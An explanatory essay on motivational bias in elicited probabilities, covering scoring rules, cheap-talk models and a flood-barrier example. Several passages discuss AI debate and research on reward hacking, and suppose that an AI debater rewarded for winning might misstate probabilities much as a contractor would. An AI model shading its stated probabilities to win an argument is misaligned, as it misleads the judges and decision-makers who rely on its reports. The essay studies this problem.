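# Motivational Bias in Probabilities Elicited from People and AI Debaters with a Stake in the Decision

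## Why decision analysts ask separately for probabilities and values

Decision analysis is a family of methods for choosing between actions with uncertain results. Governments and companies use it for questions such as where to site a power station or how much to spend on flood defence. The analyst breaks the choice into parts, asks experts how likely each outcome is, asks the people responsible for the choice how good or bad each outcome would be, and combines the answers by a fixed rule. The result can be no better than those answers. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt (2015), in *Cognitive and Motivational Biases in Decision and Risk Analysis*, point out that some analysts recommend their models as a cure for human bias, even though the models rely on human judgments. Those judgments can contain motivational bias, a distortion caused by how desirable the person judging finds an event, outcome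 or choice. An engineer who would profit from a dam may overstate the chance of a flood, and an AI system that its developers reward for winning an argument about the dam might do the same.

### Expected utility

Analysts combine the probabilities and values into an expected utility for each action. A utility is a number for how much an outcome is worth to the decision-maker. To find an action's expected utility, the analyst multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the products. The rational choice is the action with the highest expected utility.

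Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, considers someone who thinks the ice on a lake is four times as likely to bear a skater as not, which is a probability of 0.8. A one-dollar bet at even odds that the ice will hold is then worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.6 dollars on average, and refusing it is worth nothing, so maximizing expected value means betting. Stepping onto the ice has the same structure, with an afternoon's skating in place of the dollar won and a soaking in place of the dollar lost. But utility is not the same as money. A thousand-dollar bet at even odds would be a bad one for a person of moderate means, even though that person's opinion of the ice has not changed.

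The rule has a mathematical basis. As *Decision Analysis for Practitioners* recounts, Savage proved in 1954 that anyone whose preferences obey certain axioms of consistency has both probabilities and utilities. But the axioms only require each person's numbers to be consistent with each other. One person can put the chance of a flood at 0.3 and another can put it at 0.45, and both can satisfy the axioms, so a check for consistency will not find a biased probability.

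Suppose a city can build a flood barrier for $40 million. The barrier would prevent all the damage from a severe flood, which would otherwise cost $100 million. The probability of a severe flood is p.

| | Severe flood | No severe flood | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Do not build | 100 | 0 | 100p |

The city should build if 100p is at least 40, which means p is at least 0.4. Meteorologists have used the general form of this problem since the 1960s. In *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, Stephenson (2025) writes C for the cost of protection and L for the loss it prevents. He shows that always protecting costs less on average than never protecting if the probability of the event is above C/L.

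### Who supplies which number

The calculation needs both probabilities and values, and analysts get them from different people. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt write that experts typically estimate how each option would perform, and decision makers say how much each kind of performance matters. Similarly, Wintle, Mukherjee and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Reliability of Judgements*, advise conservationists to ask experts to estimate quantities or probabilities, and not to ask them what to do. A hydrologist knows more than the mayor about the river, but has no special authority on how much the city ought to give up for safety.

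The theoretical case for this division of labour comes from a dispute in the philosophy of science. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists cannot avoid value judgments. No hypothesis is ever completely verified, so a scientist who accepts one must judge that the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. Tests on samples might make it equally probable that a batch of polio vaccine is free of live virus and that a batch of roller-skate bearings is sound, yet one could reasonably ship the bearings and hold back the vaccine. Jeffrey accepted this reasoning but concluded that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses instead of accepting or rejecting them. The vaccine might be meant for children or for pet monkeys, and a mistake would have very different consequences for a physician and a veterinarian. No single verdict of "accept" or "reject"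 can serve them both, but each can apply their own utilities to the same probability.

Rudner had already argued that reporting that the probability is p means accepting the hypothesis that it is p, which requires another value judgment. Jeffrey replied that scientists should no more accept that hypothesis than any other, but he counted the objection among the weightiest against his view and allowed that such difficulties might be fatal to it. Practical analysis can work with a less complete separation of fact from value than Jeffrey wanted. Mazur, Marino and Becker (1981) argue in *Separating Disputes over Facts from Disputes over Values* that nobody needs a total separation. Values that all the contending parties share, or that are too subtle to affect the decision, can stay mixed in with the facts without harm. On this view, analysts should keep out of a probability the values that the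 parties disagree about.

Suppose the mayor thinks that a loss of 100 would cripple the city, and so counts it as 150. The threshold falls to 40/150, or about 0.27, and the city should build the barrier even if the probability of a flood is only 0.3. This is proper because the extra weight is written down and the council can argue about it. If the engineer instead raises the probability from 0.3 to 0.45 out of the same caution, the recommendation is the same, but the council cannot see that someone has made a value judgment on its behalf. Decision analysts have the same complaint about the standard safety factors in health-risk assessment, according to an appendix to a report by the US National Academies. Those factors contain implicit judgments by scientists who do not make the regulatory decision, and decision makers who are not told about those judgments find the estimate hard to interpret.

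Hidden caution can also be counted twice. Suppose the true probability is 0.2 and the loss is 100, but out of prudence the engineer raises the probability to 0.3 and the mayor counts the loss as 150. Either adjustment alone gives an expected loss of 30 (0.3 × 100 or 0.2 × 150), which is too low to justify building. The two together give 45 (0.3 × 150), which is high enough that the city builds.

### What an expert believes and what an expert says

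Morgan's *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation* defines elicitation as seeking carefully reasoned judgments from experts about an uncertain quantity or process in their own field, often in the form of probabilities. An elicited probability is what a person or an AI model states when asked how likely something is. It may differ from their credence, which is the probability they actually hold. The distinction is a little less clear in practice, since Wintle and colleagues warn that experts do not have ready-made probabilities in mind and that the elicitation procedure partly shapes their beliefs. Still, someone who thinks a flood is fairly unlikely but calls the odds nearly even has stated a probability that differs from their credence.

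A stake is anything that the person or AI giving a probability could gain or lose from the event or from the decision the probability informs. For example, a householder on the flood plain has a stake in the flood, and an engineer whose firm would build the barrier has a stake in the decision.

Suppose that engineer believes the probability of a flood is 0.3 but reports 0.45. The analyst multiplies 0.45 by the flood loss of 100, finds that the result, 45, exceeds the barrier's cost of 40, and recommends building it. By the engineer's own belief, the expected loss was only 30, so the city is worse off by 10 on average. A report of 0.35 would have cost the city nothing, because it is still below the threshold of 0.4. The analyst cannot detect the error from the model, since the arithmetic is right and 0.45 is a plausible probability. The outcome does not expose it either, because a flood with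 a probability of 0.3 happens three times in ten, and if it happens the engineer will look farsighted. The city would lose just as much if the prospect of the contract had led the engineer to sincerely believe 0.45.

A long record of forecasts can show whether a source is calibrated, which a single forecast usually can't. A source is calibrated if the events to which it gives a probability of 0.3 happen 30 percent of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Some people come close. Wintle and colleagues cite a 1977 study that found weather forecasters strikingly accurate, and another study, of 19,396 observations from horse racing, in which the chances implied by the bets correlated almost perfectly with how often the horses won. They attribute these results to fairly predictable tasks and constant feedback. Another possible reason is that bettors lose money when they are wrong,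 so their stake gives them a reason to be accurate.

The flood engineer has neither advantage. Severe floods are rare, and an auditor would need roughly forty comparable forecasts to clearly distinguish a habit of saying 0.45 instead of 0.3 from chance. Even a good record would offer little reassurance if it came from rivers where the firm had nothing to sell.

### Paying for accuracy

If analysts cannot see a credence, they can at least try to make it worth an expert's while to state it. A proper scoring rule is a payment for accuracy under which a risk-neutral expert (one who cares only about the average payment) with no other stake does best by stating their credence. The best-known one is quadratic, and carries the name of the meteorologist Glenn Brier. Let q be the stated probability, and let x be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The expert pays a penalty of

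(q − x)²

so that a confident statement costs little when it is right and a great deal when it is wrong. An expert with credence p expects to pay

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²
= (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The second term does not depend on what the expert says. The first is a square, which is zero when q = p and positive otherwise, so the expert minimises the expected penalty by stating their credence. With a credence of 0.3, the engineer expects a penalty of 0.21 for saying 0.3 and 0.2325 for saying 0.45.

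Squaring matters because a penalty equal to the plain distance between q and x would encourage people to misreport their credence. The expected penalty would be p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q, which is 0.3 + 0.4q for a credence of 0.3. That is smallest at q = 0, so someone who thought the flood 30% likely would do best by reporting that it was impossible.

Montibeller and von Winterfeldt list scoring rules among the ways to motivate truthful answers. But the proof that these rules reward truthful answers assumes that the expert cares only about the penalty. A difference of 0.0225 in the penalty may matter very little compared with the profit on a contract worth 40 million, depending on how much money the analyst attaches to each point.

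### AI debate

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily check. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed it in *AI safety via debate*. Two models each answer a question and then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. Each model is trained to win, and one model's win is the other's loss. The hope is that lying is harder than refuting a lie, so that honesty becomes the winning strategy. In the original design, the models choose their own answers and may agree. Other researchers use side assignment, telling each model what to argue. In the experiments of *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), the models had to argue for the right answer exactly half the time. The judge can also be a model. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward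 Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained one model both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise the solutions, and a weaker model judged each solution by voting eight times. A solution that won six votes earned a reward of 0.75, and its critic earned 0.25. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results and kept them out of the debaters' reward.

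Kenton and colleagues chose mathematics because its answers can be checked. But they list value judgments and trade-offs among the tasks that most need debate, and disputes about these usually involve factual probabilities. For example, Mazur and colleagues split the question of whether to license a nuclear power plant into a factual part, how many cancers a year the plant will cause, and a normative part, how many cancers a year people should accept in exchange for the electricity. Suppose the judge has settled the normative part and will approve the plant only if the chance of more than one extra cancer a year is below 10 percent. The debater arguing for the plant puts that chance at 5 percent, and its opponent puts it at 20 percent. Each debater earns its reward if the judge believes it, which gives it a stake in the decision much like the engineer's contract.

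Adversaries do not readily state their factual claims in a testable form. Mazur acted as go-between in a dispute over high-voltage power lines in New York State, where two scientific critics of the lines began by asserting that the electric fields "can cause biological effects". No study could refute that claim, because no study can rule out every effect. After the other side's experts objected, the critics rewrote it as a set of predictions that people exposed for as little as five years to the field of a 765-kilovolt line would be more likely to differ from unexposed people in growth, signs of stress and other measurable ways. Experts can assign probabilities to predictions like these. This was a single exchange of letters, and the experts who defended the lines then declined to debate the revised list, but it did separate a factual question from the political dispute.

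Irving and colleagues saw that debaters would sometimes have to supply such numbers. They suggest that when an argument combines several pieces of weak evidence, the rules can require each debater to state its confidence in every point and let the opponent attack a weak point only if the stated confidence is too high. They wanted experiments before anyone relied on this, because people often find probabilistic arguments hard to judge.

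## What counts as motivational bias

An engineer might put the chance of a flood at 0.45 when the river records support 0.3. The engineer may be lying to win the contract, may have come to believe the firm's case after months of preparing it, or may have read the records differently from everyone else. Analysts have applied the term "motivational bias" to several of these cases, using it in different senses.

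### Definitions

Montibeller and von Winterfeldt call a bias motivational if how desirable an outcome is influences the judgment, whether or not the person is aware of it. A contractor who understates a project's costs to win the bid usually knows it, but software developers underestimate how long their projects will take even when nobody is pressing them and they have nothing to gain. A cognitive bias, by contrast, is a systematic departure from the answer that a formal rule gives. Someone who thinks a flood and a power cut together are more likely than a flood alone has broken a rule of probability, regardless of what they want.

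Forty years earlier, *Probability Encoding in Decision Analysis* (Spetzler and Staël Von Holstein, 1975) defined a bias as any discrepancy, conscious or subconscious, between an expert's answers and an accurate description of what the expert knows. The bias is motivational if the expert adjusts the answers because of the personal rewards the expert expects them to bring. One of the paper's examples is a sales manager who forecasts low sales to look good when actual sales turn out higher. Someone who considered only how desirable the event was would expect the manager's forecast to be too high, because the manager wants high sales.

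Meyer, Booker and Bradshaw (1990) also measured motivational bias against the expert's own thinking rather than a rule of logic. This works well for an engineer who believes a probability is 0.3 but reports 0.45, and less well for one who sincerely believes it is 0.45 because of the contract, since that engineer's report matches their thinking.

To cover both engineers, we can compare the answer with the credence that the same person would have reached from the same evidence with no stake. Call that b, the person's actual credence c, and the elicited probability r. Then

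r − b = (r − c) + (c − b).

Suppose the engineer would have believed 0.30 without the contract, now believes 0.38, and tells the city 0.45, which is the only number the analyst sees. The total error is 0.15, of which 0.07 is misreporting and 0.08 is a sincere distortion of belief.

### Montibeller and von Winterfeldt's five kinds

Montibeller and von Winterfeldt divide motivational biases by what the person wants or feels.

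| Kind | What distorts the judgment | Evidence they cite |
|---|---|---|
| Affect | An emotional leaning for or against an outcome or option | Studies of pandemics and human-caused hazards, in which people who saw more good consequences saw fewer bad ones |
| Confirmation | A desire to confirm one's belief, which makes the search for evidence selective without one's noticing | Experiments, and studies of medical diagnosis, judicial reasoning and science |
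| Desirability of a positive event | Hope that the event will happen | Games of chance, expert forecasts, and the costs and durations of projects |
| Undesirability of a negative event | A desire to be cautious about possible harm | Mostly estimates about life events, and some deliberately conservative risk assessments |
| Desirability of an option | A preference for one of the alternatives | Only anecdotes, such as biased risk assessments at Defra, the British environment department |

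The flood engineer belongs in the last row, because the engineer wants the city to choose the barrier but does not want a flood. Experts with a conflict of interest are typically in this position. In 2015, this was the one kind of motivational bias for which the two analysts could cite only anecdotes. It is also the broadest kind, because a preference for an option can distort values as well as probabilities. Someone who wants the barrier can overstate the chance of a flood, the damage it would do, or the importance of safety relative to money.

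The fourth kind covers two opposite errors. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt first describe it as giving undesirable events too low a probability, and then as a desire to be prudent, which would normally make the probability too high. It would therefore include both a householder who cannot bear to think about a flood and an official who rounds every risk up. It is clearer to treat the householder's error as wishful thinking and the official's as caution.

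They also trace all five kinds to automatic mental associations. That may be right for the householder, but it does not fit an engineer who works out what number the firm needs and then states it. It also does not fit their own first example of motivational bias, in which an expert deliberately tries to give an optimistic forecast for a preferred action.

They consider some cognitive biases easy to correct, because the analyst can show the expert the logic or break the question into parts, but they consider all motivational biases hard to correct. Few people still insist that a flood and a power cut together are more likely than a flood alone after someone explains the mistake. The engineer's 0.45, however, contains no mistake in logic for the analyst to point out. The article still recommends several techniques for motivational biases, such as offering the expert hypothetical bets.

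### Three routes from a stake to a number

The five kinds of bias differ in motive. The choice of remedy depends more on how the motive affects the elicited probability, which it can do in at least three ways.

Misreporting is knowingly stating a probability other than one's credence. People may do this for money or for other reasons. For example, PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency, warns in its guidance on expert elicitation about experts who have taken a strong stand in the past and do not want to contradict themselves by giving weight to other views.

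Self-persuasion is a sincere shift of credence toward the side one has been given to argue. Suppose the firm asks the engineer to write its case for the barrier. The engineer looks for reasons to build, finds many, and ends up thinking that a flood is more likely than before. This is a form of motivated reasoning, the tendency to reach the conclusions one wants to reach. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) reviews the stages at which it can occur. The engineer may remember the one terrible winter better than the twenty dry ones, read mainly the studies that predict heavier rain, or check a sceptical hydrologist's paper for errors much more carefully than a friendly one. The evidence is clearest for uneven checking, while the average effect on memory is small. Some researchers think that desires cannot influence the final step, in which a person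 revises a belief in light of the evidence. If they are right, the bias comes only from how the engineer selected the evidence.

Motivated reasoning has limits because people want to see themselves as objective, so they need some evidence that would justify the conclusion they want. Hutmacher and colleagues report that it is most common where the evidence is ambiguous. For example, thirty years of river records leave much more room to argue about a once-in-a-century flood than about the river's average depth in March.

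Wishful thinking is sincerely believing that an event is more likely because one wants it to happen. A householder on the flood plain who wants to stay dry may put the chance of a flood at 0.2, when a stranger would say 0.3 from the same records. Nobody has asked the householder to argue for anything, and they gain nothing by stating a low number.

The engineer wants the contract, so wishful thinking would raise the engineer's credence that the city will build the barrier. Strictly speaking, it does not explain the engineer's 0.45 credence in a flood, which rises only if the engineer also starts to look for reasons why the city should build. An engineer might do this out of hope for the contract alone, without instructions from the firm. That case falls between the two definitions but is closer to self-persuasion, because the engineer is in effect preparing one side's argument.

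The routes call for different remedies. A proper scoring rule discourages misreporting, but it rewards an engineer who has come to believe 0.45 for stating that distorted belief accurately. Appeals to honesty don't correct the belief either, because an expert who is sincerely wrong is already being honest. Such an expert may also be more convincing than one who is lying.

### Overconfidence

Overconfidence means claiming more certainty than one's knowledge justifies, and it can occur even when people have no stake in the answer. In the 1970s, Don Wood of the oil company Atlantic Richfield gave people true-or-false questions and asked how sure they were of each answer. When they said they were 90 percent sure, they were right about 65 percent of the time. Two petroleum engineers with nothing to gain either way argued over whether John Wayne had ever won an Academy Award, and both were completely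 certain of opposite answers.

Overconfidence usually makes a range too narrow, while a stake in the decision tends to move the whole range to one side. Suppose the records justify 90 percent confidence that the highest water level in the next fifty years will be between 3 and 6 metres. An overconfident engineer might say 4 to 5 metres, which has the same midpoint. An engineer who wants to sell a barrier might say 4 to 7. Overconfidence pushes a single probability toward 0 or 1, so the first engineer might lower 0.3 to 0.15, even if the firm loses its contract as a result.

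The shape of the error does not always show whether a bias is motivational. PBL's list of motivational reasons for bias includes that an expert may hide uncertainty to look knowledgeable or authoritative. That expert also says 4 to 5 metres while privately believing 3 to 6. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt's definition fits this case poorly, because the expert need not care how high the water rises or what the city builds. Spetzler and Staël Von Holstein's definition covers it easily, because the expert is rewarded for giving a confident answer.

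### Deliberate caution

A regulator might think there is a 7 percent chance that a pesticide causes birth defects but report 10 percent, because failing to restrict a harmful product would be worse than restricting a safe one. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt count such deliberately conservative estimates as motivational bias. If the regulator presents the 10 percent as a probability, it is also misreporting, because the regulator knows it is not their credence. But unlike the engineer, the regulator gains nothing personally, and the public may share the value judgment behind the change. The regulator can avoid misreporting by writing "7 percent, raised to 10 as a safety margin".

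A regulator who is afraid of blame, however, has a personal stake and may round the risk up by more than the public would want. A missed hazard may lead to a public inquiry, while nobody may ever find out that a ban was unnecessary. PBL notes that experts who expect others to judge them by the outcome tend to be conservative in their estimates.

Caution also compounds when a risk assessment has several steps. If an assessor multiplies five quantities together and raises each one by half to be safe, the result is too high by a factor of 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, even though no single increase looks unreasonable.

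An analyst can test whether a probability has been adjusted for caution by changing the consequences of a mistake while keeping the evidence the same. Suppose the same compound, at the same dose, is also an ingredient in a malaria drug that has no substitute, so that a needless restriction would be the worse mistake. If the regulator's estimate of the chance of birth defects then falls from 10 percent to 5, the estimate must include a judgment about consequences, because the biology has not changed.

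### Honest disagreement

A toxicologist puts the chance that a new food additive is harmful at 2 percent, while most of her colleagues say 8 percent. The manufacturer offers her a job, and she takes it because she thinks the additive is safe; she would have turned it down if she had agreed with her colleagues. A critic later notices that her estimate is much lower than those of independent scientists and wrongly blames her salary for the gap, which existed before she joined.

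Her reaction to new evidence can mislead the critic as well. Suppose she thinks the chance of harm is 2 percent and the critic thinks it is 20 percent. Both then accept a new study whose result is four times as likely if the additive is harmful as if it is safe. By Bayes' rule, each multiplies their odds of harm by four, which raises her probability to about 8 percent and the critic's to 50 percent. They now disagree by 42 percentage points instead of 18, although both have used the study correctly.

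She may also examine an unwelcome study more critically than a welcome one. Hutmacher and colleagues describe a long-running dispute over whether this is irrational. One view is that if a person has good grounds for a belief, a study that contradicts it is more likely to contain a mistake, so it makes sense to look harder for one. The opposing view is that people should judge a study's quality regardless of its result, and the first argument fails anyway if they formed their belief carelessly. MacCoun (1998), in *Biases in the Interpretation and Use of Research Results*, also holds that norms of good reasoning do not rule out every bias.

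None of this shows that the toxicologist is unbiased now. She may have joined for honest reasons and then become more protective of the product once her pay depended on it. And even if every scientist at the company is honest, an analyst who consults only them will underestimate the risk, because the company attracted people who already thought the additive was safe.

### Telling the routes apart

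Hutmacher and colleagues call the basic difficulty "observational equivalence". People usually want their existing beliefs to be true, so a desire and a prior belief predict the same judgment. One answer is to measure both. They describe a 2024 experiment by Celniker and Ditto in which participants said whether they thought a policy worked and whether they supported it. The participants then rated the methods of an invented study, and only some participants knew its results. Both their beliefs and their preferences contributed to the bias in their ratings. But measuring both does not fully separate them, because a participant may believe that a policy works only because they support it.

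Random side assignment deals with this more directly. If a coin toss decides who argues for the barrier, the two sides start with the same beliefs on average, apart from chance differences. The side gap is the difference between the average probabilities that the two sides then give to the same statement. This gap must come from the assignment, because the participants, unlike the toxicologist, could not choose the side they already agreed with.

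A side gap alone does not show whether people are lying or have persuaded themselves. To find out, the experimenter needs to remove some participants' reasons to lie. Those participants can answer in private, with a guarantee that neither their employor nor the city will see the number, and be paid for accuracy. In an invented example, 400 hydrologists take part, 100 in each of four groups, and their average probabilities of a flood are as follows:

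| | Public answer, no payment | Private answer, paid for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Told to argue for the barrier | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Told to argue against it | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Side gap | 0.20 | 0.12 |

On the simplest reading, misreporting accounts for 0.08 of the public gap and self-persuasion for the remaining 0.12. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 0.15, each gap has a standard error of about 0.02, so both gaps are clearly real. The difference of 0.08 between them is less certain because its standard error is 0.03. Explaining a gap generally takes a larger experiment than detecting it.

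The simplest reading can also overstate or understate the misreporting. Hutmacher and colleagues report that incentives for accuracy reduce motivated reasoning to some degree, so the payment may have made people think more fairly as well as answer more honestly. In that case, 0.08 is too high an estimate of the misreporting. The experimenter can limit this problem by announcing the payment only after participants have prepared their arguments, although they may still reconsider before answering. Some participants may also distrust the promise of privacy or want to stay consistent with what they have just argued, in which case some of the remaining 0.12 is misreporting too.

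The side gap also does not show which side is further from the truth. The experimenter needs a fifth group of hydrologists who study the same material without a side to argue. If they say 0.33 in private, and the private answers are honest, then arguing for the barrier raised credences by 0.07 and arguing against it lowered them by 0.05.

To test for wishful thinking, an experimenter has to vary what people want without giving them a position to argue for. The experimenter could randomly give some participants a ticket that pays $50 if a river rises above a certain mark this year, and give the others a ticket that pays $50 if it does not. If the first group privately reports a higher probability that the river will rise above the mark, the likely cause is that they want the money.

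Outside the laboratory, engineers are not randomly assigned to firms. The best substitute for random assignment is often a dated record of the expert's estimate from before the stake existed. If the toxicologist wrote down 2 percent a year before the company approached her and still says 2 percent, her salary has not lowered her estimate, although it may have kept her from raising it when new evidence came in. An analyst could check for that by comparing her current estimate with those of scientists who also said 2 percent at the time but never worked for the company.

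## When misreporting pays, and what payment would undo it

A proper scoring rule makes honest reporting the best strategy only for an expert who has no other stake in the answer. Suppose a flood engineer's firm will pay the engineer a bonus if the city builds a barrier. The sizes of the bonus and of the penalty for inaccuracy then determine how far the engineer's reported probability moves from what the engineer believes.

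### How far a stake moves the report

Let the city multiply Brier's quadratic penalty by k, so that an engineer who reports r pays k(r − x)², with x again 1 for a flood and 0 for none. Reporting r with a credence of p then adds

k(r − p)²

to the penalty that the engineer expects from an honest report. Small misreports are therefore very cheap. With k = 100, moving the report by 0.01 costs 0.01 on average, and moving it by 0.1 costs 1.

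Now let the engineer receive a bonus B if the report reaches the threshold t at which the city builds. An engineer whose credence is below t has two sensible options, which are to report p or to report exactly t. Going above t would raise the penalty without raising the bonus. Reporting t pays if k(t − p)² is less than B, which means

t − p < √(B/k).

The threshold in the barrier example is 0.4. If k = 100 and B = 4, both in thousands of dollars, then √(B/k) = 0.2, so an engineer with any credence from 0.2 to 0.4 reports 0.4. An engineer whose credence is 0.3, for example, accepts an extra $1,000 in expected penalty to gain $4,000. At a credence of 0.15, the extra expected penalty would be $6,250, so the engineer reports 0.15.

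These penalties are already heavy. An engineer who honestly says 0.3 pays $9,000 if there is no flood and $49,000 if there is one, or $21,000 on average, so the city would have to offer a fee of about that size to get anyone to agree to the terms. Yet the penalties do not guarantee an honest answer when a $4,000 bonus is at stake. Raising k helps only slowly, because the affected range is inversely proportional to the square root of k. To cut the range from 0.2 to 0.02, the city would have to multiply k by a hundred, to $10 million.

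The effect is different if the decision grows with the report. Suppose the city sets the height of the barrier in proportion to the stated probability, and the engineer earns b for each unit of the report, or b/100 for each percentage point. The engineer chooses r to maximise br − k(r − p)², and the best choice is

r = p + b/(2k).

With b = 20 and k = 100, every report is 0.10 too high, except where the cap of 1 limits it. Someone who believes 0.3 says 0.4, which earns an extra $2,000 and costs $1,000. Here a larger k shrinks the exaggeration but never removes it, because a very small exaggeration costs almost nothing, while the gain from it is proportional to its size.

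An analyst who knew b could subtract 0.10 and recover the credence. Subtraction doesn't work for the fixed bonus, because a report of 0.4 may come from someone who believes 0.2 or from someone who believes 0.39. The city could still reach the right decision by announcing that it will build only if the report is 0.6 or higher. Engineers would overstate by up to 0.2 to reach that threshold, so exactly those who believe at least 0.4 would reach it. But the city would have to know the bonus, and it would wrongly decide not to build when an engineer with no bonus honestly reports 0.5. This approach also fails if the penalty is too small. With k = 10, engineers would overstate by up to 0.63, so the threshold would have to be above 1.

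### A stake in the event itself

A householder on the flood plain may care a great deal about the flood but not about the contract. The formulas above do not apply, because the householder's report cannot change whether the river rises. A risk-neutral householder still does best under a proper scoring rule by telling the truth. *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities* (Kadane and Winkler, 1988; reprinted in Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld, 1999) examines what happens when people are not risk neutral.

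Take someone who believes an event has a probability of 0.5 and who will have $200 if it happens and $100 if it does not. Let utility be the logarithm of wealth, so that an extra dollar is worth 1/200 to this person in the first case and 1/100 in the second. An analyst asks what price q they would pay for a small promissory note that is worth a dollar if the event happens. At the highest acceptable price, the expected gain equals the expected loss:

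0.5 × (1 − q)/200 = 0.5 × q/100,

which gives q = 1/3. If the analyst treats the price as a probability, the record will show 1/3 for someone who believes 1/2. The person profits from the event and still gives a number that is too low, which is the opposite of what wishful thinking would produce. The note pays out when they are already rich and need the money least.

The householder's error is in the opposite direction. If a flood would reduce their wealth from $200 to $100 and they believe its probability is 0.3, the same calculation gives a price of 6/13, or about 0.46. That is above the city's threshold of 0.4, although the householder's credence is below it. The price is honest, because the note insures them against the flood and so is worth more to them than its average payout.

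Kadane and Winkler compared promissory notes with scoring rules and lotteries. In a lottery, the expert chooses between a prize that depends on the event and the same prize with a known chance, a choice that analysts also pose hypothetically in interviews. All three methods recover the credence if utility is linear in money. If it is not, the lottery still works under the paper's "no-stakes condition", which requires that the expert have nothing else to gain or lose from whether the event happens. Scoring rules and notes misstate the credence even under that condition, although the error disappears as the payments approach zero. When an expert has both a curved utility and an outside stake, all three methods can give the wrong number, and smaller payments do not help. A tiny quadratic penalty would also draw a report of 1/3 from the person who believes 1/2.

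### Risk aversion and lottery tickets

Risk aversion distorts reports even if the expert has no stake. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (Liu and Saona, 2026) gives the example of an analyst who believes a project has a 0.75 chance of success and is paid 100[1 − (r − x)²], where r is the report and x is 1 if the project succeeds and 0 if it fails. The honest report pays 93.75 for success and 43.75 for failure, an average of 81.25. A sufficiently cautious analyst prefers a report of 0.5, which pays 75 either way. In the flood case, the same caution would raise a report from an honest 0.3 toward the threshold even without a bonus, and someone who saw only the report might mistake this for bias in favour of the barrier.

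If the city knew the engineer's attitude to risk, it could adjust for it by paying the sum of money whose utility equals each score, instead of the score itself. The city usually doesn't know, and Schlag and van der Weele (2013) prove in *Eliciting Probabilities, Means, Medians, Variances and Covariances without Assuming Risk Neutrality* that no scheme of fixed payments can then elicit a probability truthfully from everyone. The payer knows neither the expert's credence nor the expert's utility for money, and can vary the payment only with the report and the outcome. According to Liu and Saona, a 2011 result by Lambert shows that fixed payments can generally reveal only whether the expert thinks the event is more likely than not.

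Paying in lottery tickets, an idea from the early 1960s, avoids this problem. The score becomes the chance of winning one fixed prize. After the outcome is known, the analyst computes 1 − (r − x)², draws a random number between 0 and 1, and awards the prize if the number is below the score. If the project analyst believes the probability is 0.75, they win with overall probability 0.8125 by reporting 0.75, and with probability 0.75 by reporting 0.5. The only possible outcomes are winning the prize or not, so anyone who wants it prefers the larger chance, however much they dislike risk.

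This reasoning assumes that people treat a 60 percent chance of a prize as twice as good as a 30 percent chance. Schlag and van der Weele describe mixed evidence for that assumption. Selten and colleagues doubted in 1999 that paying in lottery tickets makes people behave as if they were risk neutral, but later experiments by two other groups found that it moved them in that direction. Even if the assumption holds, lottery tickets don't remove the incentive to misreport that comes from a stake in the decision. An engineer who could get a $4,000 bonus will still accept a slightly lower chance of the prize to get it, and a householder who will be poorer after a flood will still value a prize more if there is a flood.

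### Advice that nobody pays for

Most advisers face no penalty for inaccuracy. Economists call such advice cheap talk, and the standard model comes from Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). In the model, an adviser knows something that a decision-maker does not, and can send any message without penalty. The decision-maker then chooses an action that affects them both.

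In *Lecture 4*, part of a graduate course at MIT, Wolitzky (2024) works through the simplest version. The adviser knows a number between 0 and 1, and the decision-maker considers every value equally likely. The decision-maker wants the action to match the number and loses the square of the difference. The adviser wants the action to exceed the number by a fixed amount, called the bias, and loses the square of the distance from that preferred point. The number could be the engineer's credence in a flood, and the action could be the height of the barrier as a fraction of the tallest design. In this example, the bias is 0.1.

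Exact numbers are not credible here. If the city took every number at face value, an engineer who believed 0.3 would say 0.4. A city that expected this would subtract 0.1, so the engineer would say 0.5, and the exaggeration would have no natural stopping point. A coarse message can still be credible. Suppose the engineer says only whether the credence is below or above some cut c. On hearing "below", the city builds to the middle of that range, c/2, and on hearing "above" it builds to (1 + c)/2. An engineer exactly at the cut must find the two heights equally good, so the preferred height of c + 0.1 must lie halfway between them:

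c + 0.1 = c/2 + 1/4,

which gives c = 0.3. The two heights are 0.15 and 0.65, and an engineer who believes 0.3 wants 0.4, which is 0.25 from each. Anyone who believes less prefers the lower barrier and says so, and anyone who believes more prefers the higher one. "Below 0.3" and "above 0.3" are all the city can learn.

In general, each range must be longer than the one below it by four times the bias. With a bias of 0.1, the ranges have lengths of 0.3 and 0.7, and there is no room for a third. A bias of 0.05 allows three ranges, and with a bias of 0.25 or more the adviser can't convey anything. Crawford and Sobel proved that equilibria (patterns in which neither party gains by changing behaviour alone) always take the form of ranges in a much wider class of cases. Kono and Kandori (2021), in their *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found incorrect statements in the proof that such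 equilibria exist and repaired the proof, so the theorem still holds.

The engineer also loses from this. The city's average loss is the variance that remains after it hears the message, which is 0.031 in the example. The engineer's average loss is that variance plus the square of the bias, or 0.041. If the engineer could guarantee honesty, the city's loss would be zero and the engineer's only 0.01. Advisers with a moderate bias may therefore welcome a contract that commits them to telling the truth. Even the coarse message is not guaranteed, because there is another equilibrium in which the engineer says anything at all and the city ignores it.

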